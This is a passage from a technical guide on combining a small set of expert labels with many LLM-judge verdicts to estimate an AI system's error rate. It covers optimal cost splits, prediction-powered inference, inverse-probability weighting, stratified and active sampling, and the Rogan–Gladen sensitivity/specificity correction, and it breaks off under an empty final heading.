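At the best split, an extra dollar reduces the variance equally whether the developer spends it on labels or on verdicts. One more label reduces the bracket by about (1 − ρ²)/n², and one more verdict by about ρ²/M². Dividing each by its price and setting them equal gives:

(1 − ρ²)/(c_expert × n²) = ρ²/(c_judge × M²)

n/M = √[(1 − ρ²) c_judge / (ρ² c_expert)]

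Suppose an expert label costs $20 and a verdict costs 2 cents. With ρ² = 0.43, the best n/M is √(1.33 × 0.001) = 0.036, or about 27 verdicts per label. Because of the square root, this ratio changes slowly with prices. If verdicts cost a tenth of a cent, one-twentieth as much, the best number of verdicts per label rises only to about 122.

Using expert labels alone, the developer needs 400 labels, at a cost of $8,000, to reach a standard error of 2.0 points. With the best split between labels and model verdicts, the developer reaches the same precision with about 235 labels and 6,400 verdicts for about $4,800, nearly all of which still goes to the experts.

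The exact ratio of verdicts to labels isn't critical. The worked example has 51 verdicts per label, almost twice the recommended number, and costs $8,408. At the best ratio, the same money would buy 409 labels and 11,200 verdicts, and would lower the standard error from 1.523 to 1.515 points.

### When the judge isn't worth paying for

If verdicts were free, the best λ would make any correlated judge worth using. When they cost money, the developer could have spent it on more labels. At the best split, the variance for a given budget is:

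variance = Var(Y) × [√((1 − ρ²) c_expert) + √(ρ² c_judge)]² / budget

With labels alone it is Var(Y) × c_expert / budget. The judge is worth paying for if the first is smaller, which rearranges to:

c_expert/c_judge > [1 + √(1 − ρ²)] / [1 − √(1 − ρ²)]

In the example, √(1 − ρ²) is 0.756, so the break-even ratio is 1.756/0.244, or about 7. With $20 labels, using the judge saves money as long as a verdict costs less than about $2.80. Ordinary model judges cost far less, though one that runs code or searches the web to check a long answer could come closer to that price.

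Murakami expressed the same condition as a minimum correlation. The cheap measurement is worthwhile when its correlation with the costly one exceeds 2√A/(1 + A), where A is the cheap measurement's price divided by the costly one's. When a label costs 1,000 times as much as a verdict, any correlation above about 0.06 is enough.

The condition can fail when labels are cheap and the judge is weak. The best judge in Lyu and Thompson's comparison explained 8.5% of the variation in workers' ratings, so the break-even ratio is 45. If a worker's rating cost 50 cents and a judge's verdict cost 2 cents, the ratio would be 25, and the money would be better spent on more ratings.

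### Planning from a target precision

Developers often start from the precision they need. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, builds a planning method for this case. It starts from n*, the number of human ratings that would give the required precision without a judge, and finds the combinations of ratings and verdicts that match it:

1/n* = (1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/M

Kim derives the formula by treating the outputs without labels as missing data, an approach covered in the next section, and calls the result the first principled basis for deciding how many human labels to collect alongside a model judge. It may be the first for model judges, but the formula is algebraically the same as Murakami's from 1950. Kim doesn't assign prices to ratings and verdicts, so the cost calculation above is a useful complement.

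The required number of human ratings never falls below n*(1 − ρ²), however many verdicts the developer collects. In one of Kim's examples, the study needs the precision of 200 human ratings and ρ² is 0.7. With 2,000 verdicts, 65 human ratings are enough, and the floor is 60. Extra verdicts help much less when the judge is weak. If a study needs the precision of 100 human ratings, going from 200 to 400 verdicts reduces the ratings required from 33 to 25 when ρ² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 when it is 0.1.

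In the worked example, halving the width of the original interval would take 1,600 expert labels without the judge. With 20,400 judge verdicts, it would take about 946 expert labels, and more verdicts could not reduce that number below 914.

Kim contrasts this with a common practice in which researchers collect a few expert labels only to show that the judge agrees with them often enough, then report the judge's verdicts alone. The weighted estimator uses the labels in the estimate itself, and the judge doesn't have to pass an agreement threshold to be useful.

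The plan depends on ρ², which the developer has to guess or measure in a pilot study. If the value they use is too high, they will buy too few labels. For example, with ρ² = 0.43 and 20,400 verdicts, about 231 labels should match the precision of 400 labels used alone. If ρ² turns out to be 0.30, the 231 labels match only about 328, and the interval is ±4.3 points instead of ±3.9. The interval is still valid because the developer computes it from the data collected, not from the pilot. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low ρ² or checking how the required number of labels changes over a plausible range.

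## Expert labels as missing data

Kim's planning formula came from treating the outputs without expert labels as a missing-data problem. On this view, each of the 20,400 outputs has a label the experts would give if asked, and 20,000 of these labels are missing because nobody asked. Medical statisticians developed much of the theory for such problems, because patients drop out of trials and some measurements are too invasive or expensive to take on everyone. The theory provides a general estimator, and the estimators in the last two sections are special cases of it. The theory also shows whether a better use of the same verdicts could narrow the interval further.

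### Two ways for labels to be missing

Let D be 1 if the experts labelled an output and 0 if they didn't, and let π be the chance that D is 1. Labels are missing completely at random if π is the same for every output, whatever its label, verdict or content. Drawing 400 of the 20,400 outputs at random guarantees this, with π = 1/51.

Missing at random is a weaker condition than missing completely at random. It allows π to vary with anything the developer has recorded for every output, such as the judge's verdict. But among outputs with the same recorded values, errors and non-errors must be equally likely to be sent to the experts.

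Suppose the developer sends the experts 4% of the flagged outputs and 1% of the passed ones, for reasons the next section explains. About 39% of the labelled outputs will be errors, nearly twice the target rate, because the sample contains too many flagged outputs. The developer can correct for this by counting each labelled output 1/π times, so a flagged one counts 25 times and a passed one 100 times. The weighted share of errors then averages 20%, which is the correct rate.

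Neither condition holds if the experts skip the outputs they find hardest and those outputs are more often errors. Weighting by the verdict can't correct for this, because an output's chance of being labeled depends on the label it would get.

### Building the estimator

The estimator has three steps:

1. Give every output a prediction m(F), which is a guess, based on the judge's verdict, at the chance that the experts would call it an error.
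2. For each labelled output, take the residual Y − m(F) and divide it by π, since the output stands in for 1/π outputs.
3. Add the two for each output, counting the second as zero where there is no label, and average over all 20,400.

estimate = average over n + N outputs of [m(F) + (D/π)(Y − m(F))]

Statisticians call this the augmented inverse-probability-weighted estimator. Dividing by π is the inverse-probability weighting, and the predictions are the augmentation. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2025) traces the estimator to a 1994 paper by Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao. They studied missing explanatory variables, but their theory also covers missing outcomes.

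If the developer uses the error rates among flagged and passed outputs, 60% and 2.9%, as predictions, each output contributes one of six values to the average:

| | No expert label | Experts find an error | Experts find no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 0.60 | 0.60 + 51 × 0.40 = 21 | 0.60 − 51 × 0.60 = −30 |
| Judge passes | 0.029 | 49.6 | −1.4 |

Only the average of these values matters, so it is not a problem that 21 or −30 makes no sense for a single output. Experts find errors in 60% of the flagged outputs they label, so the values for those outputs average 0.6 × 21 − 0.4 × 30 = 0.6, which is the correct error rate for the flagged group.

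The developer chooses the predictions, and certain choices give the earlier estimators. If m is zero for every output, the estimate is the experts' figure alone. If m is F, it is the difference estimator, except that the judge's average now covers all 20,400 outputs. If m is λF, it is the weighted estimator of PPI++. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the augmented estimator as a class of estimators, one for each prediction rule, and notes that a poor rule can make the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

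### The best prediction and the efficiency bound

To find the best rule, write M for n + N as before. When exactly n outputs get labels, the variance is:

variance = Var(Y)/M + (1/n − 1/M) × Var(Y − m(F))

The first term is the sampling noise that would remain if the experts labelled all 20,400 outputs, and in the example it amounts to a standard error of only 0.3 points. The second is the cost of the missing labels. The predictions affect only Var(Y − m(F)), so the best rule is the one that leaves the least variation in the residuals. Within a group of outputs with the same verdict, the squared distance from a single number is smallest when that number is the group's average. The best prediction is therefore the conditional mean E[Y given F], the average expert label among outputs with that verdict. In the example:

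E[Y given a flag] = 0.18/0.30 = 60%

E[Y given a pass] = 0.02/0.70 = 2.9%

Var(Y − m(F)) = 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.0286 × 0.9714 = 0.0914

variance = 0.16/20,400 + (1/400 − 1/20,400) × 0.0914 = 0.000232

The standard error is 1.52 points, the same as for PPI++ with the best λ. With 0/1 verdicts, the straight line of PPI++ already passes through both groups' averages, so it is the best possible rule.

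This figure is also a limit on what any method can do. In large samples, the error of a well-behaved estimator is approximately an average of one term per output. Statisticians call that term the influence function, because it measures how far the output moves the estimate. With the best predictions it is:

m(F) − θ + (D/π)(Y − m(F))

This is the efficient influence function, the one with the smallest variance. Its variance divided by M is the semiparametric efficiency bound. No regular estimator can have a lower variance in large samples unless the developer adds further information or assumptions. "Regular" excludes estimators such as one that always reports 20%, which has zero variance and is right in the example but would be wrong at any other target rate.

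Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that when expert labels and model verdicts are both 0/1, optimally tuned PPI++ and the maximum likelihood estimate reach the bound. Plain PPI does not, and the Rogan–Gladen estimator, covered in a later section, does worse still. In their simulations, with judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time, PPI++ and the efficient estimator gave nearly identical intervals, typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of plain PPI. So with 0/1 verdicts and no other information, a more sophisticated correction isn't worth looking for.

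The developer has to know more about each output to get the standard error below 1.52 points with the same 400 labels. Suppose half of the flagged outputs are long answers, and the judge's flags are right on 40% of those but on 80% of the short ones. Predicting 40% for the long answers and 80% for the short ones, instead of 60% for both, reduces the standard error to 1.42 points.

In principle, the developer could condition on the entire text of each output. That would make the judge redundant, because its verdict is computed from the text and adds no information to it. Ji and colleagues explain that a pre-trained model is still valuable because it is close to impossible to learn from a few hundred labels how a text relates to the experts' opinion of it. The model has already learned much of that relationship from huge amounts of data.

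### Graded scores need a curve

A straight line can be a poor choice once the judge gives more than two scores. Suppose the judge scores each output from 1 to 5, with these invented results:

| Judge's score | Share of outputs | Share that are errors | Prediction of the best straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | −9% |
| 2 | 25% | 4% | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | 7% | 30% |
| 4 | 15% | 50% | 49% |
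| 5 | 10% | 95% | 69% |

The target rate is still 20%, but errors are rare up to a score of 3 and then rise steeply, so a straight line fits poorly. With 400 labels, the line gives a standard error of 1.53 points. Converting the scores to 0/1 verdicts, with 4 and 5 as flags, lowers it to 1.46 points, even though this discards most of the scores' detail. Predicting the actual share of errors at each score lowers it to 1.35 points. The 400 labels then give the same precision as about 880 expert labels alone, compared with 680 under the line.

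By the same reasoning, plain PPI is the best choice if the score is calibrated, because it uses the score itself as the prediction. Calibrated means, for example, that 30% of the outputs with a score of 0.3 are errors. A 0/1 verdict is calibrated only if the judge is never wrong.

Chen and colleagues simulated a graded judge using a set-up from Ji and colleagues. Each output had a true quality on a continuous scale, and the judge sorted the outputs into three categories numbered 1, 2 and 3. Average quality was 1 in the first category, 2 in the second, and anywhere from 3 to 9 in the third, with a standard deviation of 1 within each. For each setting, they drew 2,000 outputs, labelled between 5% and 20% of them, and repeated this 500 times.

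When the third category averaged 3, the categories were evenly spaced, and all the corrected intervals had the same width. As the third category's average rose, coverage stayed near the intended 90%, but the widths began to differ. Plain PPI gave the widest intervals, a straight line gave somewhat narrower ones, and a flexible curve or a separate average for each category gave the narrowest.

Ji and colleagues derive variance formulas for this set-up, which can be used to calculate the size of the gap. With the third category at 9 and 100 labels, the 90% interval is about ±0.49 for plain PPI, ±0.31 for the straight line and ±0.21 for the category averages. The straight line would need around 270 labels to match the category averages. This case favours the category averages, though, because the simulated judge never puts an output in the wrong category and the spacing is extremely uneven.

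### Recalibrated PPI

Ji and colleagues turn the idea into a general method, recalibrated PPI, which also works for regression coefficients and other statistics:

1. Split the labelled outputs at random into three folds.
2. Use one fold for a first rough estimate of the target.
3. On a second fold, train a flexible model to predict the quantity that the correction needs, from the judge's score and any explanatory variables in the analysis. For an average, this amounts to predicting the expert label.
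4. On the third fold and the unlabelled outputs, compute the corrected estimate, with a weight that plays the part of λ.
5. Rotate the folds and average the three estimates.

As in PPI++, the weight keeps the estimate at least as precise as one from the labels alone in large samples, however poor the curve is. If the curve approaches the conditional mean as the sample grows, the method reaches the efficiency bound. Ji and colleagues credit this safeguard to a 2000 paper by Chen and Chen.

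They tested the method on wine reviews, estimating how critics' ratings, on a scale from 80 to 100, varied with price after adjusting for region. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, read each review and rated the wine from 1 to 5. Most of its ratings were "good" or "very good". To get an interval 0.35 wide, the analysis needed 2,457 critics' ratings without the model, 2,389 with PPI++ (less than 3% fewer) and 1,875 with recalibration (24% fewer). Some of the reduction from recalibration may be due to price and region, which the recalibration step also used.

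The gains were much smaller in the other two applications. Recalibration needed 4% to 6% fewer labels than PPI++ for a chest X-ray classifier that was given the image but not the patient's age or sex, and 5% to 6% fewer for a toxicity model trained on Wikipedia comments and applied to those on news sites. The wine result seems the most relevant to model judges, which often give coarse scores that bunch at one end of the scale.

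All three applications used at least a thousand labels, and a developer with 400 has less data for fitting a curve. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) proposes learning the curve from expert labels on related tasks instead. The interval stays valid because the correction still comes from labels for the current task.

### What a known labelling probability guarantees

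So far the developer has known π exactly. If they use a wrong value instead, the average contribution of outputs with verdict F is:

E[Y given F] + (1 − true π / assumed π) × (m(F) − E[Y given F])

The second term is the bias. It is the product of the error in the labelling probability and the error in the prediction, so it is zero if either error is zero. This property is called double robustness. Suppose flagged outputs reach the experts 1.5 times as often as the developer assumes, and the developer uses the raw verdict, 1, as the prediction for them. The bias on flagged outputs is −0.5 × 0.4, or −20 points. Flagged outputs are 30% of the total, so the estimate averages 14% instead of 20%. Replacing the prediction of 1 with 0.6 would remove the bias, as would using the correct labelling probability.

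A developer who draws the sample at random sets π, so the first error is zero. The estimate is then unbiased however wrong the prediction is, as with the difference estimator.

Researchers who analyse existing records usually don't know how likely each label was to be present, so they have to estimate it. According to Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, they typically have to assume that the probability model and the prediction model both approach the truth fast enough as the sample grows. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) takes a middle position for model judges. It assumes that the chance of a label depends only on a calibrated version of the judge's score, then treats that chance as roughly equal for all outputs because the sampling was close to uniform.

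π must be known, and it must also be above zero for every output. If answers in one language have no chance of being sent to the experts, there are no expert labels to correct the predictions for that language.

### Regressions on corrected labels

Egami and colleagues built design-based supervised learning on this guarantee for social scientists, who often have a language model classify documents and then run a regression on the labels. Such a regression might test whether one party's politicians post more hate speech. The method replaces each document's label with its contribution to the augmented estimator and runs the usual regression on those values. A developer could regress the 21s, −30s and 0.6s in the earlier table on answer length to find out whether longer answers contain more errors. Egami and colleagues train the prediction model in folds, as in cross-prediction, with both the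 language model's label and the explanatory variables as inputs.

One test was to estimate how common various categories were in existing datasets, with 100 expert labels each. On a misinformation task, the language model classified 77.6% of documents correctly, but the uncorrected rate from its labels was 9 points off, and the interval around that rate contained the true rate in only 0.6% of samples. The corrected interval contained the true rate in 96.2% of samples, and the typical error (root mean squared) was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On a toxicity task, the model classified only 56.6% of documents correctly, and its uncorrected rate was 34.8 points off. The corrected interval contained the true rate in 94.8% of samples, but the typical error was 4.9 points, barely below the 5.0 for expert labels alone. The model, flan-ul2, is now old, and a better one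 would save more expert labels.

In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared this method with PPI and with expert labels alone. They used four text datasets covering product reviews, misinformation, biographies and offensive German posts, and four models as annotators, including DeepSeek v3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each combination, they estimated a five-coefficient logistic regression 250 times and measured how far the estimates were from those of a regression on all the expert labels. They used at least 200 expert labels because the corrections became unstable with fewer.

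Averaged over datasets and annotators, PPI was closer to the full regression than the expert labels alone at every sample size. Design-based supervised learning was closer still at almost every size, perhaps because its prediction model also uses the explanatory variables. But on the misinformation dataset it did worse than both PPI and the expert labels alone at every size. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues ruled out problems with convergence and preprocessing, and found no obvious feature of the dataset, such as how often the models agreed with the experts, that would have predicted the failure. They suggest that dividing by labelling probabilities may have made the estimates unstable. Another possible cause is that the method gives its predictions full weight, with no λ to reduce that weight when the prediction model fits badly.

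## Choosing which outputs the experts label

In a plain random sample of 400 outputs, the judge flags about 120 and passes about 280. The experts find errors in only about 3% of passed outputs, so most of those 280 labels add little information. Labels on flagged outputs are much harder to predict, because 60% of those outputs are errors. The developer can narrow the interval by sending the experts more flagged outputs and fewer passed ones. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the developer still selects outputs at random and knows the selection probabilities.

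### Splitting the labels between flagged and passed outputs

The oldest way to do this is stratified sampling. As in Neyman's double sampling, the developer fixes how many outputs to label at random in each class, or stratum, instead of leaving the numbers to chance. Let W be a stratum's share of all outputs, σ the standard deviation of the expert labels within it, and k the number of labels it gets. Apart from a tiny term for the 20,400 outputs being a sample themselves:

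variance = sum over strata of W²σ²/k

One more label in a stratum reduces this by about W²σ²/k². At the best split that reduction is the same in every stratum, since otherwise moving a label from one to another would help. So k should be proportional to W × σ, a rule known as Neyman allocation. For 0/1 labels, σ is √(error rate × (1 − error rate)), which gives:

| | Share W | Error rate | σ | W × σ | Labels |
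|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.30 | 60% | 0.490 | 0.147 | 223 |
| Passed | 0.70 | 2.9% | 0.167 | 0.117 | 177 |

The standard error falls from 1.52 to 1.33 points, and the interval narrows from about ±3.0 to ±2.6. The 400 labels now give the same precision as about 900 random labels without the judge, up from 690. With this split, 304 labels are as good as 400 drawn at random and corrected with the best λ.

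The split doesn't have to be exact. Giving each stratum 200 labels raises the standard error only to 1.34 points. But if more than about 315 of the 400 labels go to flagged outputs, the estimate is less precise than one from a plain random sample with the best λ. With 370, the standard error is 2.27 points, worse than ignoring the judge, because only 30 labels represent about 14,000 passed outputs.

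The developer doesn't know σ in advance, and a small pilot can estimate it poorly. In a pilot of 10 passed outputs, the experts would find no errors about 75% of the time. The estimated σ for passed outputs would then be zero, and the formula would assign every remaining label to the flagged outputs. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, a 2026 paper on sampling a model's answers repeatedly, cites a 2024 result by Cai and Rafi that noise from a small pilot can make estimated Neyman allocation worse than an equal split. *TS-Neyman* (2026) instead updates the allocation as labels arrive, using Thompson sampling, which bases each choice on values drawn at random from those that are plausible given the data so far.

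According to Kim, large savings from unequal sampling also require a judge that predicts human ratings well in some strata and poorly in others.

### Strata built from the judge's scores

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) combined stratified sampling with PPI++ in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*. Each stratum gets its own correction and λ, and the best number of labels for a stratum is proportional to W times the standard deviation of Y − λF within it. If the strata are "flagged" and "passed", F is constant within each one, so this rule is the same as the one above. Fisch and colleagues prove that when each stratum's share of the labels equals its share of the outputs, stratifying never makes the estimate less precise than PPI++ in large samples.

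The method was tested on machine-written summaries (the Seahorse dataset), answers with a supporting document (AttributedQA) and the galaxy images used to test the original PPI. Each test sorted the items into ten strata by the automatic rater's score. The number of labels per stratum was chosen without a pilot, by estimating the variation within each stratum from the rater's confidence. The interval is valid in large samples even if that confidence is wrong, because the confidence affects only how many labels each stratum gets.

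On the three datasets, PPI++ gave intervals about 10%, 20% and 25% narrower than human labels alone, and the stratified version gave intervals up to about 20%, 30% and 35% narrower. Fisch and colleagues say that 300 human ratings on Seahorse gave roughly the precision of 600. These figures are not quite consistent, because a 20% narrower interval is equivalent to having only about 1.6 times as many labels, so a factor of two is probably a high estimate.

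Much of this gain may come from the strata alone. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, took datasets with complete human labels, hid the labels, and compared ways of choosing and using a quarter of them. Their baseline method sorted items into ten bins by judge score, sampled each bin in proportion to its size, and took the weighted average of the human labels with no correction. On three datasets of human preferences, random sampling without the bins had a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than this baseline. (Mean squared error is the average squared distance from the true value, and equals the variance if the estimate is unbiased.) With the bins, the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%.

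This makes sense because the bins and the correction use the same information. A random sample may contain too few high-scoring outputs. Sampling by score prevents most of that imbalance, while λ adjusts for it afterwards. The number of bins still has to suit the number of labels. In one of their cases, spreading 100 labels over 40 bins left 30 bins with two labels each, and halving the number of bins gave a more accurate estimate.

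Liu and colleagues also tried learning the allocation from pilot labels, and pulled the learned numbers towards those implied by the judge's scores. Compared with using the scores alone, this reduced the error for 17 of 19 systems on AttributedQA, but helped in only one of eight cases on the preference data. Even on AttributedQA, intervals that pooled the pilot labels with the later ones contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

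Pooling the pilot labels with later ones can cause bias because the pilot results determine how many more labels a stratum gets. If the pilot happens to show no errors among passed outputs, that stratum gets few further labels and its estimated error rate stays close to the low pilot figure. If the pilot shows several errors, the stratum gets many more labels, which bring the high estimate back down. The pooled error rate for that stratum is therefore too low on average.

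### Active inference

Strata give every output in the same group the same chance of an expert label. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, let the chance vary from one output to the next. In the batch version, where the developer has all the outputs and a fixed judge, the method works like this:

1. Score the judge's uncertainty about each output. For a yes/no label, this is twice the probability the judge assigns to its own verdict being wrong, so it runs from 0 (certain) to 1 (a coin flip). For numerical ratings, a second model, trained on past data, predicts the size of the judge's error.
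2. Divide each score by the average score and multiply by 400/20,400. The result is π, the output's chance of going to the experts.
3. For each output, draw at random with probability π whether the experts label it. The total varies a little around 400.
4. Compute the augmented inverse-probability-weighted estimate, in which each labelled output's correction counts 1/π times.

With M for the total number of outputs, the variance is:

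variance = [Var(Y) + average of (Y − F)²(1/π − 1)] / M

For a given expected number of labels, this is smallest when π is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on outputs of that kind, measured as the square root of the average of (Y − F)². This is Neyman's rule applied to single outputs. If the developer has only 0/1 verdicts and uses the error rates of 60% and 2.9% as predictions, active inference gives the same standard error as the strata, 1.33 points. Any further gain requires a judge whose output distinguishes doubtful flags from reliable ones.

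### Why the draw has to be random

Having the experts label only the 400 outputs where the judge's confidence is lowest, instead of choosing outputs at random, would not correct the estimate. Those 400 are 2% of the total, so replacing the judge's verdicts on them with expert labels can move the overall rate by at most 2 points. A raw rate of 30% could not fall below 28%, and the target is 20%. Weighting cannot fix this, because it requires every output to have some chance of being labeled, and the outputs outside the 400 have none.

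The developer also cannot assume that the judge makes the same mistakes where it is confident as where it is unsure. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that checking mostly low-confidence outputs can under-represent errors among confident ones, so the estimate must account for how the outputs were sampled. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) notes that AcTracer, a method for evaluating language models that picks items partly by matching the model's confidence, has no theoretical guarantee of being unbiased.

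### Updating the judge as labels arrive

In the sequential version, the developer goes through the outputs one at a time and can use the labels collected so far to retrain the judge and change the labelling rule. Each output's contribution to the estimate has the same form as before, but F and π now come from the current judge. The estimate is still unbiased because F and π depend only on earlier outputs when the developer randomly decides whether to label a new one. For the interval to be valid, the judge and the rule must also eventually stabilize. To avoid finishing with unused labels, Zrnic and Candès spread the budget evenly over the outputs and occasionally use any leftover labels regardless of the judge's confidence.

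Their experiments used surveys and protein data rather than model judges. The table gives the reduction in labels needed for an interval of the same width, with a fixed model:

| Quantity estimated | Compared with labels alone | Compared with PPI and random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's messaging after the 2020 US election | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
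| Relation between age and income in California | about 80% | over 60% |
| Relation between two properties of proteins | over 75% | 20–25% |

Coverage was close to the intended 90% throughout. The last column shows the extra saving from choosing which outputs to label. For the yes/no questions, it is about the same as the 24% in the worked example. It is much larger for income, probably because errors in predicting income vary widely between people and some people affect the slope more than others. For the election and income results, half of the data was used to train the models, and the savings exclude those labels.

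The sequential version is mainly useful when the initial model is poor. Zrnic and Candès trained one on only 10 survey answers. If they left that model unchanged, active inference could do worse than random labelling. With retraining after every 100 new answers, active inference needed about 30% to 35% fewer labels than random labelling.

### When the judge is confidently wrong

An output with a very small π gets a very large weight. Suppose a different judge gives 10,000 outputs a 2% chance of being an error and the other 10,400 a 37% chance, so the target rate is about 20%. If π is proportional to the judge's uncertainty, the experts label only about 20 of the 10,000 outputs given a 2% chance, and each label gets a weight of 506. A single error among those 20 raises the estimate by 2.4 percentage points.

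The next table compares labelling rules for this judge, with its probabilities as predictions and an average of 400 labels. The last column shows the results if the judge is overconfident and 6% of the outputs it is confident about are errors.

| Labelling rule | Chance of a label, confident outputs | Chance of a label, other outputs | Standard error if 2% is right | Standard error if it is really 6% |
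|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 1.96% | 1.96% | 1.80 | 1.92 |
| Proportional to uncertainty | 0.20% | 3.66% | 2.00 | 2.94 |
| Half of each | 1.08% | 2.81% | 1.59 | 1.84 |
| Best possible | 0.87% (1.30% if 6%) | 3.01% (2.60% if 6%) | 1.58 | 1.82 |

Overconfidence makes the interval from the proportional rule nearly half as wide again. It can also hide the damage. In about three samples out of ten, the experts would find no errors among the confident outputs they label, and the interval would then be too narrow. (Rare errors cause this kind of trouble more generally, as a later section explains.)

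Even when the judge's probabilities are exactly right, the proportional rule does worse than equal chances in this example. For a yes/no label, the typical error is √(probability × (1 − probability)), which is 0.14 at 2% and 0.48 at 37%. The second group should therefore have about 3.4 times the labelling chance of the first, but the uncertainty score gives it 18.5 times. The score only roughly approximates the ideal rule, and it gives confident outputs too small a chance of being labelled.

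When Liu and colleagues used the judge's confidence to allocate labels on AttributedQA, the error fell for 13 of 19 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but rose by 71.7% for another. In the best case, the human labels did not vary at all in the five lowest-scoring bins, so moving labels out of them did not increase the error. In the worst case, the scores in the top bin were close to 1, which implied almost no variation, so the rule cut that bin from 25 labels to five even though humans approved only 77% of the answers in it.

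Liu and colleagues then altered the judges' confidence directly. Making the probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 cases, and making them less extreme reduced it in 20. This suggests that a developer should usually treat a judge as less certain than its probabilities indicate.

### Mixing with uniform sampling

Zrnic and Candès anticipated the problem and recommended mixing the active rule with equal chances, as in the third row of the table. They choose the proportions from past data when possible and otherwise use half and half. The mix limits how large a weight can get. With 400 labels from 20,400 outputs, an equal-chance label has a weight of 51, so no weight can exceed 102 under a half-and-half mix. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed mix of 70% active rule and 30% equal chances, which would limit weights to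 170 in this example. Its method covers quantities that compare pairs of outputs, such as how often a classifier scores an error higher than a non-error.

A fixed mix of the active rule and equal chances can still be a poor one. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use the data to choose the mix. They define a path of sampling rules from the active rule to equal chances, and choose the point with the lowest estimated variance. To estimate the variance, they model the judge's errors using an initial batch of expert labels, which counts towards the budget. In large samples, if they locate the best point accurately, the final estimate is at least as precise as one from either end of the path.

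With few initial labels, the error model may itself be wrong. The safeguard is to consider every set of error estimates within a certain distance of the fitted ones, and pick the point on the path whose worst case is best. Cross-validation sets the distance, which is large when the error model is poor. The rule then moves towards giving every output an equal chance of being labelled.

A geometric path, which multiplies powers of the two probabilities instead of averaging them, worked best in their tests. Halfway along it, the chance of labelling an output is proportional to the square root of the uncertainty. For yes/no labels, this is close to the ideal rule, which may partly explain why the path did well.

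One set of tests used labels and stated confidence from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on three tasks: the political leaning of news articles, the politeness of online requests, and misinformation in headlines. Sampling in proportion to the model's stated doubt often gave wide intervals, because the model was overconfident. The robust version was essentially never worse than this method or random labelling, and was sometimes much better than both. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the result is sensitive to how much error the safeguard allows for.

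### Learning the labelling rule

In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) drop the assumption that the chance of labelling an output should rise in proportion to its uncertainty. OPAL instead fits a smooth curve that sets the labelling chance for each level of uncertainty, choosing the curve with the smallest estimated variance that stays within the budget. The optimisation is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. The curve can level off where the judge's reported uncertainty is near zero, which would have avoided the worst of the loss in the invented example.

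OPAL also tailors the rule to the quantity the developer wants to estimate. Suppose this is a comparison of the odds of an error in two languages, one much less common than the other. Each output in the rarer language has more influence on the comparison, so OPAL selects it for labeling more often than an equally uncertain output in the common language. Estimating the two error rates separately would not include this adjustment.

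Ma and Candès tested a comparison of this kind on chest X-rays, estimating how the odds of an enlarged heart differ between patients over and under 40. Experts labeled 10% to 20% of the images. For every number of labels tested, OPAL was more precise than standard active inference, PPI with random labels, and labels alone. At best, it matched the precision of nearly three times as many labels.

For a developer with a model judge, the comparison between robust sampling and simple stratified sampling may matter more than the comparison with random labelling. Liu and colleagues adapted robust sampling to AttributedQA. Their simple baseline sampled outputs from each score bin in proportion to the bin's size and averaged the expert labels. Robust sampling was more accurate than random labelling with the same pilot for 18 of the 19 systems, but more accurate than the baseline for only four. Liu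 and colleagues recommend starting with the baseline and giving outputs unequal chances of selection only when there is evidence that this helps.

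## Correcting with the judge's sensitivity and specificity

Epidemiologists have a similar problem to developers who use a model judge, because a cheap medical test is sometimes wrong. They usually measure the test's sensitivity and specificity, then work out which rate of disease would produce the share of positive results they see. This removes the bias and is easy to explain, but in the worked example it gives a wider interval than the 400 expert labels alone.

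### Solving for the target rate

Rogan and Gladen set out the correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). It starts from the formula for the raw judge rate:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity)(1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives:

p = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

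In the example this is (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15/0.75 = 0.20, the correct target rate.

This judge would flag 15% of the outputs if none were errors and 90% if all were. So when the target rate rises by 1 point, the judge's rate rises by only 0.75 points, and the formula corrects for this by dividing by 0.75. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge flags good and bad outputs equally often. The denominator is then zero, and the verdicts contain no information about θ.

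In practice the developer estimates both rates from the labelled outputs. In the sample used in earlier sections, the judge flagged 69 of 78 errors (88.5%) and passed 275 of 322 good outputs (85.4%). It flagged 30.1% of the other 20,000 outputs. These figures give an estimated error rate of 21.0%, compared with 20.6% from the difference estimator and 20.1% with the best λ.

The formula can also give a negative error rate, which is impossible. This happens when the judge flags a smaller share of outputs than its estimated false-alarm rate. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, say this is common. With the judge in the example and a target rate of 1%, it would happen in about a third of samples. The usual remedy is to report zero.

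### Where the uncertainty comes from

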